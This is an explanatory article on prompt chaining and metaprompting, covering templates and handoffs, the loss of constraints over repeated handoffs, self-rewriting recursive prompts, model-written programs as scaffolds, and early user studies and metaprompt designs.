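# Metaprompting and prompt chaining: when a language model writes its own prompts

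## Prompts, templates and prompt chaining

Prompt chaining and metaprompting are ways to organise work for a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Both split a job into several runs of the model and pass text from one run to the next. In prompt chaining, people write the instructions for every run in advance, and the model's output from earlier runs is used in later ones. In metaprompting, the model writes some or all of the instructions itself. Both practices developed around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, because people could give it a new task in ordinary language without further training.

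### One call to a model

A *call* is one run of a model on one piece of text, and the *prompt* is all the text the model receives in that call. The user's question is often a small part of it. Many prompts open with a *system prompt*, which contains the application developer's standing instructions. *Prompting best practices*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, includes a minimal example in which a one-sentence system prompt gives the model the role of a Python coding assistant and a user's question about sorting follows. A prompt may also include documents, worked examples, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. All of this has to fit into the *context window*, the limit on how much text a model can process in one call.

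A model keeps no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the interface through which developers reach Claude is stateless, so the program around the model has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because a program keeps resending the transcript. If a long job outgrows the context window, the program may ask the model for a summary and continue from that, or let the model save notes to files and open them later. Either way, the new call has only the text in its prompt, so if a summary leaves out a condition that the user set earlier, the model will continue without it.

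The *scaffold* (Anthropic's word is "harness") is the ordinary software around the model that makes the calls, moves text between them and runs tools such as a search engine. A scaffolded model resembles a computer in some ways. The model acts as the processor, the prompt as working memory and saved files as the disk, while the scaffold determines which operation comes next. Both systems also store instructions and data in the same form. A prompt holds both as text, and only conventions such as headings and tags separate the request to summarise a document from the document itself. However, a scaffolded model is less reliable than a computer. A processor returns the same sum every time, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers and some poor ones, and a model may produce a different one on each run.

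Developers can also change a model's behaviour by *finetuning* it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose and so altering its weights (the numbers that determine its output). A prompt affects only the call it is used in, whereas finetuning affects every later call to that model. Anthropic prefers prompts because finetuning can make a model lose some of its general knowledge, and because people can read a prompt to see exactly what information the model has.

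### How a chain works

A *template* is a prompt written in advance with marked gaps, or *slots*, for text to be added later. *Prompt chaining* joins several templates in a fixed series, so that the output of one call fills a slot in a later one. Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) introduced the idea under that name in *AI Chains*, first circulated in October 2021. They drew partly on crowdsourcing, where organisers divide large jobs into pieces small enough for one worker. They reasoned that giving each call a narrower task would ease three weaknesses of the models of the time, which did badly on tasks with several reasoning steps, drifted or repeated themselves in long texts, and could give different results when a prompt's wording changed slightly.

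Google Cloud's *Break down complex tasks into simpler prompts* works through a chain for a telecommunications company that wants to learn from its customers' comments. In shortened and reworded form, its three templates look like this:

```
STEP 1
List the main problems in these customer comments.
One sentence per problem, with semicolons between them.
Comments: {{CUSTOMER_FEEDBACK}}

STEP 2
Put each problem into a category: reliability, price,
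customer support or other. Return the result as JSON.
Problems: {{OUTPUT_OF_STEP_1}}

STEP 3
Recommend specific actions for each category.
Return the result as JSON.
Categorised problems: {{OUTPUT_OF_STEP_2}}
```

Suppose a customer writes that the line failed twice on Monday and that nobody picked up the phone. The scaffold copies the comment into the first template's slot and calls the model, which might return two short sentences, one about the line and one about the phone. The scaffold copies those sentences into the second template and calls the model again. The output pairs each problem with a category in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. The third call turns the pairs into recommendations. The model writes all the intermediate text but none of the instructions in the templates. Each transfer of text from one call to the next is called a *handoff*.

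The third call doesn't receive the customer's original comment. If the first output omits the unanswered phone, later steps can't recover that detail unless the developer gives the third template a second slot for the comment.

The mathematics of this is brief. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey methods that spend extra computation while a model is in use, and they write a single prompted call as

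$$y = f(x;\, p_\theta, z, \phi)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $p_\theta$ the language model with its weights $\theta$, $z$ the instruction or examples that specify the task, and $\phi$ any other settings. The function $f$ is the procedure that produces text from all of these. If $z$ is an instruction to multiply two numbers and $x$ is a pair of numbers, $y$ is the attempted product. In a template, $z$ is the fixed wording and $x$ is whatever fills the slot. A chain of three calls is then a composition of functions:

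$$y = f_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1$$

The order runs from right to left. In the survey's example, the job is to write a story: $f_1$ drafts an outline, $f_2$ turns each part of it into full text, and $f_3$ edits the result to the required length. With the instructions for each step written out, the same chain is

$$y_1 = f(x;\, p_\theta, z_1, \phi), \quad y_2 = f(y_1;\, p_\theta, z_2, \phi), \quad y_3 = f(y_2;\, p_\theta, z_3, \phi)$$

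The chain's designers choose $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ before the first call, but in metaprompting a model's output can replace one of them.

Simple composition gives each step only the output of the step before. Many chains are more generous, and the survey has a second formula that covers them. With $u$ for the intermediate text,

$$u \sim g(u \mid x), \qquad y \sim g(y \mid x, u)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the text on the left is drawn at random from the distribution $g$, since a model's output can vary. The second line keeps the original input $x$ alongside the intermediate text $u$, just as the extra slot kept the customer's comment.

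### Parallel and conditional forms

The feedback chain is *sequential*, so each step starts after the previous one finishes. When parts of a job do not depend on one another, the scaffold can make the calls in *parallel* and combine the results. In Google Cloud's example of a record shop, one call counts sales for each record, another counts streams, and a third uses both outputs to recommend a stock list of about 20 records, giving sales roughly three quarters of the weight.

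Parallel calls save time, but none of them has access to what the others are producing, so their results can contradict each other. In a study reported in *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), one participant built a chain that outlined a story, expanded each point in a separate call and joined the paragraphs. The story's hero, Morris, hated eating flies at the beginning but seemed to like them by the last sentence.

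In the *conditional* form, the output of one call determines which template comes next. *AI Chains* includes a design for people who type with their eyes and need to enter as few letters as possible. The first call classifies the user's input. If it is an abbreviation such as "LTSG", a second template prompts the model for possible expansions ("Let's go", "Let's get") and the user picks one. If it is a phrase, a different template prompts the model to complete the sentence. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this pattern routing and recommends it where the categories are distinct and the classification is accurate, since a misclassified input gets the wrong template.

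Even in a conditional chain, the model only selects among paths that a developer has defined. Anthropic calls these systems, in which predefined code directs the calls, "workflows". It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process.

### Checks between the steps

Text passes through the scaffold between calls, so developers can add a check there. The simplest check is a few lines of ordinary code. In Anthropic's example of such a "gate", one call writes an outline, the program tests whether the outline meets certain criteria, and a second call writes the document only if it does. A model can also do the checking. A classifier can screen an output for abusive language, or one call can review a draft against a list of requirements before another revises it. People can check outputs too. PromptChainer, a visual tool in which users draw a chain as boxes and connecting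 lines, lets them stop the chain at breakpoints, edit an output and send the corrected text onward.

Chains need such checks because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and nothing repaired a failure, the whole chain would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Changes in output format can also break a chain. PromptChainer describes three months of work with two engineers and three designers who were building chains, during which a small edit to one prompt could turn its output from short phrases into a numbered list that the next step could not use. The tool therefore includes ready-made functions for tasks such as splitting a numbered list into items. It also marks named slots with double square brackets, and renaming a slot in a template updates the matching input in the diagram.

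Wu and colleagues then watched three designers and one developer, all from Google, build chains with PromptChainer. All four succeeded. Their chains averaged 5.5 steps, some of which were ordinary code. The sessions showed that a fault in one step can come from another. The participant with the story about Morris wanted it to finish with the words "The End", and at first had the outline step add them as a last point. The paragraph step expanded that point into a paragraph that repeated "The End" over and over. The solution was to add the words with a line of code at the end of the chain instead. The study can't show how often chains work, because it had only four participants and they had prepared their tasks and draft prompts beforehand. But participants could trace failures like this one because they could read each step's output.

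### The AI Chains user study

For the user study in *AI Chains*, the larger early test, Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people, including software engineers, linguists, designers and data analysts. All had at least seen a demonstration of a language model, and half had never written a prompt. Ten participants rewrote a blunt review of a colleague's presentation as a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each of three problems. The other ten made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris, and the cards had to be varied and personal.

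Everyone did their task twice, once with each interface, in varying order and with up to 25 minutes per attempt. One interface, Sandbox, was a single text box where people could write any prompt, run the model and edit the result. The other presented a chain the researchers had built for the task. For the review, the first step split the criticism into separate problems, the second proposed improvements for each, and the third wrote the paragraph. Both interfaces used the same model, which was similar to GPT-3 in its ability to follow prompts.

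Participants rated the two interfaces on seven-point scales:

| Statement rated | Chaining | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Gave me control | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Helped me think through the task | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Results met the goal | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt collaborative | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Was transparent | 5.4 | 3.8 |

All five differences were statistically significant, though the one for collaboration only narrowly (p = .04). The participants knew which interface they were rating. Two outside judges also compared each person's two results, without knowing which interface had produced them, and preferred the chained one in 85 and 80 per cent of cases.

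According to the logs, people reran an unchanged prompt in 51 per cent of Sandbox runs, hoping for a better result, compared with 36 per cent of runs with the chain. Of the edits people made with the chain, 77 per cent refined the model's text, compared with 41 per cent in Sandbox. They also discarded the model's text much less often with the chain.

Interviews suggest why participants felt more in control with the chain. Nine said they were readier to intervene because changing one step left the others alone. They could keep an intermediate result they liked and experiment with later steps. Four of the flashcard makers raised the temperature, which sets how random the output is, for brainstorming topics and lowered it for translation, but none of them did so in Sandbox. One participant tried to reproduce the whole chain in Sandbox's single box and ended up with tangled text that they were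 "very nervous to edit". However, nine participants found the chain more complex and harder to learn, four had questions about how a change would affect the final result, and three preferred Sandbox for trying things out.

The study compared a free text box with a chain that experts had designed for the task, so the gain combines the effect of separate calls with that of a good plan that participants did not have to invent. Sandbox users had some of the plan too, since the researchers offered them default prompts, and nine of the ten people on the review task worked in two stages there. The results are therefore good evidence that people work better with visible, editable steps, but weaker evidence that splitting a task improves a model's answers by itself.

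That second claim is also dated. Anthropic's older advice listed accuracy as the first benefit of chaining, because each subtask would get the model's full attention. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and says that Claude now does most multistep reasoning within a call or by delegating work on its own. The guide still recommends an explicit chain for developers who need to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce an order of steps.

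### What "metaprompting" means

The word "metaprompting" has had several meanings, some of which overlap with chaining. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Use GPT-3 to generate GPT-3 prompts*, one user presented a GPT-3 prompt that generated more prompts. Another replied, "I call this method a 'metaprompt'", and a third recalled the term from a February 2021 research paper. In this sense, a metaprompt is a prompt that elicits another prompt. Anthropic still uses the word this way in its *Prompt engineering overview*, which offers a "metaprompt" recipe to developers who need a first draft of a prompt.

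Other writers use the term differently. *AI Chains* uses "meta-prompting" to mean asking a model to elaborate on a problem before solving it. The researchers Mirac Suzgun and Adam Kalai gave the same name to a system in which a lead model divides a job and writes the prompts for other model calls. The investor Garry Tan uses it to mean a method of improving prompts. In *Metaprompting is a skill everyone who uses AI needs to master*, he describes taking one prompt through 27 versions by running it, criticising the output and refining the instruction.

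An early exchange in the forum thread *Tuning the prompt?* conflated nearly all of these ideas. A user asked whether it made sense to have GPT-3 generate many similar prompts and keep those that worked best. The reply was that this "is called 'meta prompt' or 'prompt chaining'". The user had proposed a search for better prompts, in which a model writes the candidates and a test selects among them. Such a search and a fixed series of templates can each be used without the other.

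From here on, *metaprompting* means having a model write instructions that form part or all of the prompt for a later call. A *metaprompt* is the human-written instruction that tells the model to do this. Automatically improving prompts and having a lead model direct other calls both count as metaprompting when a model writes the instructions. Asking a model to elaborate on a problem counts only if the result is then used to instruct another call.

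The difference between metaprompting and chaining is still a matter of degree. In least-to-most prompting, which Welleck and colleagues class as a chain, the model breaks a problem into sub-questions in a first call and answers them in turn in later calls. Each sub-question fills a slot in a template, as a customer's complaint would, but it is also the instruction for the next call.

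## What changes when the output becomes the whole next prompt

The contrast between prompt chaining and metaprompting fits in one line of notation. Let $M(p)$ be the output of one call on the prompt $p$, with instruction and input joined into a single text. In a chain, the scaffold puts the output $y$ into a fixed template $T$, so the next prompt is $T(y)$. In pure metaprompting, the next prompt is $y$ itself:

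$$\text{chaining: } y_{n+1} = M(T(y_n)) \qquad\qquad \text{pure metaprompting: } y_{n+1} = M(y_n)$$

$T$ may differ from step to step, as it did in the customer-feedback chain, but people write every version of it beforehand. The second formula is a special case of the first, because a template with one slot and no other words returns $y$ unchanged. In practice, though, a template with fixed words limits which prompts can occur. If it ends with the line "Do not name any customer", every prompt made from it contains that line, and the model's previous output can contradict the line but can't delete it. When $y$ is the whole prompt, the next prompt can be any text, including text that omits the original task entirely.

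### Between a slot and a whole prompt

Many systems fall between these two. In the table, $x$ is source material such as a document, $S$ is a fixed system prompt, and a plus sign means that one text follows another.

| The model writes | Next prompt | What people have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Material for a data slot | $T(y)$ | The instruction, the format and the order of steps |
| An instruction for a slot | $T(x, y)$ | The wording around the slot |
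| The whole task | $S + y$ | The standing rules in the system prompt |
| Everything | $y$ | Only the scaffold's code, outside the prompt |

The customer-feedback chain belongs in the first row, and least-to-most prompting, with its model-written sub-questions, belongs in the second.

Subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are a current example of the third. A subagent is a separate instance of the model that usually starts with an empty conversation. Developers can give it a system prompt and restrict its tools in advance, but the main agent assigns the task and passes on only the prompt it writes. Anthropic therefore advises including any file paths, error messages and earlier decisions the subagent will need. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

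Suzgun and Kalai's system in *Meta-Prompting* (2024) comes closer to the last row, because its worker calls receive only the instructions that the lead model wrote for them. But each answer goes back to the lead model, whose prompt still contains human-written instructions and the full history.

### One essay, two methods

The task of critically assessing an argumentative essay shows how the two methods divide the work. David Shapiro, who made videos about GPT-3, tried this task in the forum thread *Using metaprompting to allow GPT-3 to design its own cognitive tasks*. Anna Mills had given him the problem, and the essay was her own "Wouldn't We All Cross the Border?". SPSCC's *Reading and Understanding Arguments*, a chapter of a college writing textbook, reprints the essay and summarizes its policy claim, which is that the border should not make criminals of undocumented immigrants. Mills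 argues that crossing must be ethical because most people in desperate circumstances would do it without feeling guilty. She concedes that completely open borders would endanger security.

Shapiro's own prompts appear in his video. The prompts below are a reconstruction of the job and do not use his wording. As a chain, it might look like this:

```
STEP 1
State the main claim of this essay, the reasons the author
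gives for it and any objection the author concedes.
Essay: {{ESSAY}}

STEP 2
List two strengths and two weaknesses of the argument.
For each, quote the sentence of the essay it concerns.
Essay: {{ESSAY}}
Outline: {{OUTPUT_OF_STEP_1}}

STEP 3
Write a critical assessment in four paragraphs, making each
point once. Refer to the author as {{AUTHOR}}.
Outline: {{OUTPUT_OF_STEP_1}}
Strengths and weaknesses: {{OUTPUT_OF_STEP_2}}
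```

These templates would work for an essay on school uniforms just as well, because nothing in them refers to borders. In the pure form of metaprompting, a person writes only the first prompt:

```
METAPROMPT
The goal is a critical assessment of the essay below.
Write the complete prompt for the next step towards it.
The next call will receive your text and nothing else, so
copy the goal, the essay and these rules into it.
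When no steps remain, write the assessment itself instead,
beginning with the word FINAL.
Essay: (full text)
```

A good output, and so the whole of the second prompt, might be:

```
The goal is a critical assessment of "Wouldn't We All Cross
the Border?" by Anna Mills, copied in full below.
Mills argues that if most desperate parents would cross a
border without guilt, then crossing is ethical. Test that
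step. Look for an act that most people would excuse under
pressure but that is still wrong, and decide whether the
argument survives the comparison.
Then write the complete prompt for the next step. Copy your
finding, the goal, the essay and these rules into it.
When no steps remain, write the assessment itself instead,
beginning with the word FINAL.
Essay: (full text)
```

The middle paragraph shows the benefit of the method. It sets a more specific task than "list two weaknesses", and nobody could have put it in a template without reading the essay first. The drawback is that the model also has to reproduce the goal, the rules and the essay in every prompt to keep them available. If the second prompt left out the essay, the third call could not quote from it. A chain avoids this problem because its scaffold copies the essay into a slot with ordinary code.

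Shapiro's experiment seems to have mixed the two methods. The chapter list in Class Central's *Metaprompting with GPT-3 to Dynamically Generate Arguments* includes deconstructing an argument, generating a list of possible outputs and prompt chaining in Python. The result was 19 paragraphs long, and Shapiro described it as a bit repetitive. It introduces the essay several times, and at least five paragraphs repeat the criticism that Mills offers no concrete solution. It also contradicts itself. In one paragraph Mills is criticised for ignoring the security risks of open borders, but a later one correctly notes that she acknowledges them. The second-to-last paragraph states that the essay lacks a solution to those risks, but the final sentence states that it offers a potential one. A reply in the thread pointed out this last contradiction, though it also called the descriptions of strengths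 and weaknesses excellent overall. None of the 19 paragraphs addresses whether an act becomes ethical because most people would do it without guilt, although the essay depends on that step.

The third paragraph begins "Eligan argues", although nobody called Eligan had anything to do with the essay. According to the same reply, the prompt had asked for signal phrases such as "Eligan argues", using a random name as an example, and GPT-3 copied the name as if it were the author's. One fix, suggested in the same reply, is to tell the model explicitly to substitute the real author's name. Another is to give the template a slot for the name, like `{{AUTHOR}}` above.

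The mistake shows that a model can take an example inside an instruction for a fact about the material. It is not evidence that GPT-3 designed its task badly, because a person had written the line about Eligan. In metaprompting, such a mistake can become part of the instructions. If an early call had written "Assess Eligan's argument" as the next prompt, every later call would have started from the wrong name, and only a copy of the essay with Mills's name on it could have exposed the error.

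### A prompt that rewrites itself

Konwinski (2023) built a working example of the pure case, which computes the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Slightly shortened and reworded, the prompt is:

```
You are a recursive function, written in English.
FIB_INDEX = 2, MINUS_TWO = 0, MINUS_ONE = 1, CURR_VALUE = 1
Repeat this whole text, but update the variables to the
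next step of the Fibonacci sequence.
```

The output is the same text with new numbers, and it becomes the next prompt. At each step the old `MINUS_ONE` moves into `MINUS_TWO`, the old `CURR_VALUE` moves into `MINUS_ONE`, and their sum becomes the new `CURR_VALUE`. When the model makes no mistakes, the variables run as follows:

| Prompt | FIB_INDEX | MINUS_TWO | MINUS_ONE | CURR_VALUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
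| Written by Konwinski | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Response 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Response 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The prompt therefore contains both a program (the sentence that asks for a repeat) and its state (the four numbers). Anyone could discard the history and restart the computation from any of these prompts. Konwinski first describes running the loop by hand, pasting each output back into OpenAI's Playground, and then automates it with a short Python function. If a text begins with "You are a recursive function", the function sends it to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and applies the same check to the output.

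In Konwinski's recorded run, response 16 gave 2504 instead of the correct 2584. A model that added the two previous numbers would then give 1597 + 2504 = 4101 instead of 4181, and every later value would be wrong too. But Konwinski saw cases in which correct numbers followed a wrong one, so the model was apparently recalling the sequence from its training data and not always adding. When asked for the whole sequence in a single call, the model produced it from memory with some errors, which supported this explanation. Recall can correct a wrong number here because the Fibonacci sequence is famous. An unfamiliar task has no memorised answer, so a wrong intermediate result is more likely to stay in the prompt.

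Konwinski also tried a harder kind of recursion. To continue the Fibonacci sequence, the model needs only the latest values. But a program that computes the factorial of 11 as 11 times the factorial of 10, and so on down, leaves a multiplication unfinished at every level. It has to keep a list of these multiplications, which programmers call a stack. Konwinski put the stack in the prompt. The model added items to it correctly, but after reaching the bottom it failed to work back through them to the answer.

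### When the output is a program

Konwinski's Python function still fixes one decision, because it always sends the entire output, unaltered, to the same model. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives the model that decision as well. The model's output is now a program, and the scaffold only runs it:

$$\text{self-call}(\text{prefix}) := \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\text{prefix}))$$

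The model completes a prefix, and the scaffold runs the completed text as code. That code might read a file, combine its contents with selected parts of the old prompt, and call the model with the result. The closest earlier design, the recursive language model, also runs code that the model has written, but the scaffold, rather than that code, starts the main model's next turn.

O'Connor's formal account makes the contrast between $T(y)$ and $y$ more precise. It treats a scaffold as a function from the current state and the model's output to the next state. Roughly, the scaffold's policy is fixed if some states are out of reach whatever the model writes. A template fixes the policy in this sense because every prompt it produces contains the template's wording. At the opposite extreme, the model can reach any state of the system, or of a copy that it could not tell from the original. O'Connor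 proves that running the output as a program is enough to allow this, because the model can reach any given state by writing a program that produces it.

By the same reasoning, a model could write a program that behaves like any computable scaffold, including an ordinary chain. People could also build a program written by a model into a scaffold. Since both arrangements can express the same policies, O'Connor says the difference is who writes the policy.

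Letting a model write its own prompts adds no computing power in principle, because a model with fixed prompts and enough memory can already run any algorithm. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) used one system prompt for every call. The model read a small window of a longer text, the scaffold added the model's output to the end, and the window moved along. Under that prompt, a Llama 4 model correctly carried out all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so can run any algorithm if it has enough text to work on. An earlier paper by Schuurmans, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), reached a similar result with a finite set of prewritten prompts and an external memory. A model that writes its own prompts may still have an advantage, because nobody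 needs to work out the right instructions beforehand.

O'Connor's tests suggest that models make modest use of this freedom. None of the models had been trained in the programming language, SPELL, and they learned it from the prompt. On ordinary coding tasks, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs that imitated a standard agent loop, with one call per turn, and trimmed old tool results from the prompt. It could do more when a task required it. It successfully ran an auction among three copies of itself in all eight trials, but a game in which each copy rephrased the previous one's sentence worked in only four of eight.

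### Number of steps and stopping

A chain of three templates makes three calls, while a prompt that asks for its own successor can lead to three or three hundred, depending on what happens along the way. This suits jobs whose length nobody can estimate, such as finding the cause of a software fault. A developer can also make a chain open-ended by repeating one template in a loop, as Lewandowski and colleagues did with their system prompt. Metaprompting also allows different kinds of steps that nobody listed beforehand.

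An open-ended process needs a rule for stopping. Konwinski's first prompt in the repository *Recursive LLM prompts* has no end condition and could in theory run forever, so the repository also contains a version with one. In that version, the prompt has to make the model write something different once the goal is reached, and the Python function has to detect the difference. The program stops too early if the model accidentally changes the opening words halfway through, and it keeps running if the model doesn't change them after reaching the goal. The word FINAL in the essay example has the same weakness.

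No test of the starting prompt can determine in general whether a loop of model calls will stop. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, and the same limit applies to the loop because it can run any algorithm when its memory is unlimited. In practice, developers set limits outside the model. Anthropic lets them cap how deeply subagents can create further subagents, how many run at once and how much a query may spend. Its example forbids nesting, allows five subagents at a time and stops the query when the estimated cost reaches $5. The guide recommends these limits even when a prompt already tells Claude not to delegate, because the instruction only steers the model, while the program enforces the limits. These limits can interrupt unfinished work. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code labels the result as partial so that the main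 agent can take this into account.

### What survives a handoff

In pure metaprompting, an instruction reaches the next call only if the model copies it. This includes the instruction to copy. If Konwinski's model had left out the sentence asking for a repeat, the next call would have received no instruction to write another prompt. The Python function checks only the first five words, so it would not have detected the omission immediately. The model could drop a rule anywhere else in the prompt without stopping the loop.

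Small losses add up over many handoffs. Suppose a user wants the essay assessment to express no opinion on immigration itself, and each handoff preserves this constraint with probability $s$. If the handoffs are independent, $s$ stays the same throughout and nothing restores a lost constraint, the probability that it survives $n$ handoffs is

$$P(n) = s^n, \qquad P(20) = 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

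A constraint that has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each handoff is lost in about a third of 20-handoff runs. After 35 handoffs, it is more likely to be lost than kept. To have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 20 handoffs, it would need about a 99.7 per cent chance at each one. If a job has five constraints, each with an independent 98 per cent chance per handoff, all five survive 20 handoffs only about 13 per cent of the time.

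If a chain repeats the constraint in every template, every prompt contains it, though the model may still not follow it. If each of 20 calls follows it with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 outputs comply is again about 67 per cent. But a lapse does less damage in a chain, because the next prompt contains the constraint again and the next call can follow it or even correct the earlier mistake. In pure metaprompting, later calls have no record of the constraint after a lapse.

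The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If 98 per cent of constraints were worded so prominently that the model always copied them, and the rest disappeared at the first handoff, 98 per cent would survive 20 handoffs, not 67. Survival can also fall below 67 per cent if prompts grow longer and the model handles details near the end less reliably. The figure of 0.98 is only an example, and researchers have measured actual drift in separate experiments.

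The calculation applies to a chain in which each call receives only what the previous one wrote. If a lead model instead keeps the user's request and writes 20 separate tasks from it, every worker is one handoff away from the original request. Each task then has a 98 per cent chance of including the constraint, and an omission in one does not affect the others.

Developers of coding tools face the same problem with compaction, where a model continues a long conversation from its own summary. *Handoff (No More Compaction)*, from the coding agent Amp, criticised this as lossy, especially when a tool stacks one summary on another. Amp replaced compaction with a handoff command. The user stated the next goal, and the model drafted an opening prompt for a new conversation, with a list of relevant files. The user could edit the draft before sending it.

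Amp (2026) later dropped the command and brought back compaction, which now runs automatically when the context window is 90 per cent full, because the leading models had become good at it. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) still prefers an explicit handoff prompt, because compaction makes it hard to tell which assumptions have survived. The two positions are compatible, since a better model can preserve more assumptions without making it easier to spot the ones it loses.

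Copying with code avoids accidental loss. The scaffold can add the user's constraints to every prompt, which turns $y$ into $S + y$ and makes those lines as safe as the wording of a template. In SPELL, the model's own program can refer to its entire text by name and pass it on exactly, without generating it again, so an instruction disappears only if the program removes it. GPT-5.4 removed a lot in O'Connor's tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks. At medium reasoning effort, it used 7 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) with SPELL and 51 million with OpenAI's Codex CLI. At high effort, SPELL solved 40 of 80 tasks at about half the cost of Codex, which solved 43. O'Connor's possible reasons for SPELL's lower accuracy include excessive pruning, differences in prompting and the effort of learning an unfamiliar language.

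## Instructions that make a model write a prompt

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) introduced the term "metaprompt" in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which draws on their work with GPT-3. They observed that a prompt written for one type of task often worked much better than a general one, but took people a long time to write. They proposed a general text that becomes a specific prompt when someone combines it with a question.

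### Phrases, templates and experts

The simplest metaprompt in Reynolds and McDonell's paper is an opening phrase. GPT-3 only continued text, so a question that called for an immediate verdict forced the model to commit to an answer with its first token, which they compared to taking a test without scratch paper. If the prompt ends with "This problem asks us to", the natural continuation is to restate the problem, and the model can then explain how to solve it.

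A similar phrase, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", led GPT-3 to write a usable prompt for an analogy question from the SAT, an American college entrance test. The task was to find a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The procedure GPT-3 wrote was to identify the relationship in the original pair, do the same for each of the five options, choose the closest match, and eliminate poor fits if the answer was still unclear.

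The same phrase did not lead GPT-3 to the right answer on a short calculation. Given $f(x) = x \cdot x$ and asked for $f(f(3))$, GPT-3 wrote $3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 27$ in its first line. It then correctly stated that $f(3) = 9$, which should have led to $f(9) = 81$, but repeated 27. Reynolds and McDonell warn that reasoning produced after an answer only rationalises it, and that seems to have happened here.

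Their fill-in template constrains the model more by alternating human-written fragments with short stretches of generated text. For the analogy question, the template introduces a review of the options and supplies the first one, "fledgling" and "experience". GPT-3 then defines both words. After each token, the program uses GPT-3 to calculate how probable the next fragment would be at that point, and it inserts the fragment when the probability peaks. The drawback, as with a chain, is that a person has to know the right procedure beforehand.

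In a third example, the model chooses an expert. Reynolds and McDonell had found that a famous name could replace paragraphs of instructions, because GPT-3 associated the name with a set of opinions and assumptions. They wrote a short story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, dead or alive, real or fictional. The machine chose Elon Musk to answer how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned. The story's narrator was surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The rest of the text depends on this choice, even if it is a poor one.

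The Expert Generator comes closest to metaprompting as defined here because the model generates the expert's name, which then becomes part of the instruction for the text that follows. Given only the opening phrase, the model writes the method and the answer in one output. Reynolds and McDonell measured only ordinary prompts for translating French into English and did not score any of these metaprompts. They recommended testing metaprompts on a range of tasks and models because each generated step could lead the model away from the task.

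### Asking for a framework first

Shapiro, whose essay experiment appears above, used a similar idea in the forum thread *Metacognition and embedded models within GPT-3*. He believed GPT-3 contained many specialised methods that it used only when the prompt named them. It returned four general tips when he asked for advice about anxiety. A request for a tutorial on dealing with anxiety using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) produced seven, including advice on challenging negative thoughts and on situations the person avoids.

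To avoid having to know about CBT, Shapiro proposed asking the model for a suitable framework first. As templates, in reworded form, the method is:

```
STEP 1
Which mental models, frameworks or protocols help with
{{PROBLEM}}?

STEP 2
Write a tutorial on dealing with {{PROBLEM}}, using
{{FRAMEWORK_FROM_STEP_1}}.
```

The order of the steps is fixed, but the model supplies the part of the second instruction that determines the approach. For anxiety, GPT-3's list of frameworks included CBT. Shapiro conceded that this could be luck, because people discuss anxiety so often online, and then tried a less common subject, conflict resolution. GPT-3 named the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument and described its five styles, such as avoiding and compromising.

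These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Shapiro attributed the better anxiety answer to the term "CBT", but he had also changed "advice" to "tutorial", which by itself invites a longer and more structured answer. He did not show the second step of the Thomas-Kilmann example. The instrument tests how a person tends to handle conflict, so a second prompt built on it might produce a personality assessment for someone who wanted to settle an argument.

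### The parts of a modern metaprompt

Later models follow direct instructions, so a current metaprompt can simply describe the prompt it should produce. OpenAI's *Prompt generation* publishes the one behind the Generate button in its Playground, a web page where developers try out prompts. The metaprompt is the system prompt, and the developer's request follows as the user's message. Suppose a heating company wants to rate emails by urgency. Its developer adds that a smell of gas is always urgent and gives one example: "High, because the boiler has failed." An output that follows OpenAI's rules might be:

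```
Rate the urgency of an email sent to a heating company.

# Steps
1. Identify the fault and the people it affects.
2. Consider what could happen if the repair waited a week.
3. Choose a rating: high, medium or low.

# Output Format
JSON with two fields in this order: "reason" (one sentence)
and "urgency" (the rating).

# Examples
Input: [email from a customer whose boiler has failed]
Output: {"reason": "The boiler has failed.", "urgency": "high"}

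# Notes
A smell of gas always means a high rating.
```

The metaprompt opens with its goal, a detailed system prompt for a given task. The model has to work out the task's objective, constraints and expected output, then state the task concisely in the first line of the prompt.

Several rules protect what the developer has already written. The model may improve a simple prompt freely, but in a complex one it should only clarify and add what is missing, without changing the structure. It should keep the developer's details, examples and variables, so the rule about gas stays in the notes. These instructions address the loss of constraints when the model writes the prompt, but only by asking it to copy those constraints.

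OpenAI's most emphatic rule, partly in capitals, is that reasoning must come before conclusions. This makes Reynolds and McDonell's point about premature verdicts a standing instruction. A model produces text from left to right, so a reason written after the rating can't influence the rating. If the developer's examples put the conclusion first, the model has to reverse the order, which is why the rating "high" now comes after the mention of the boiler.

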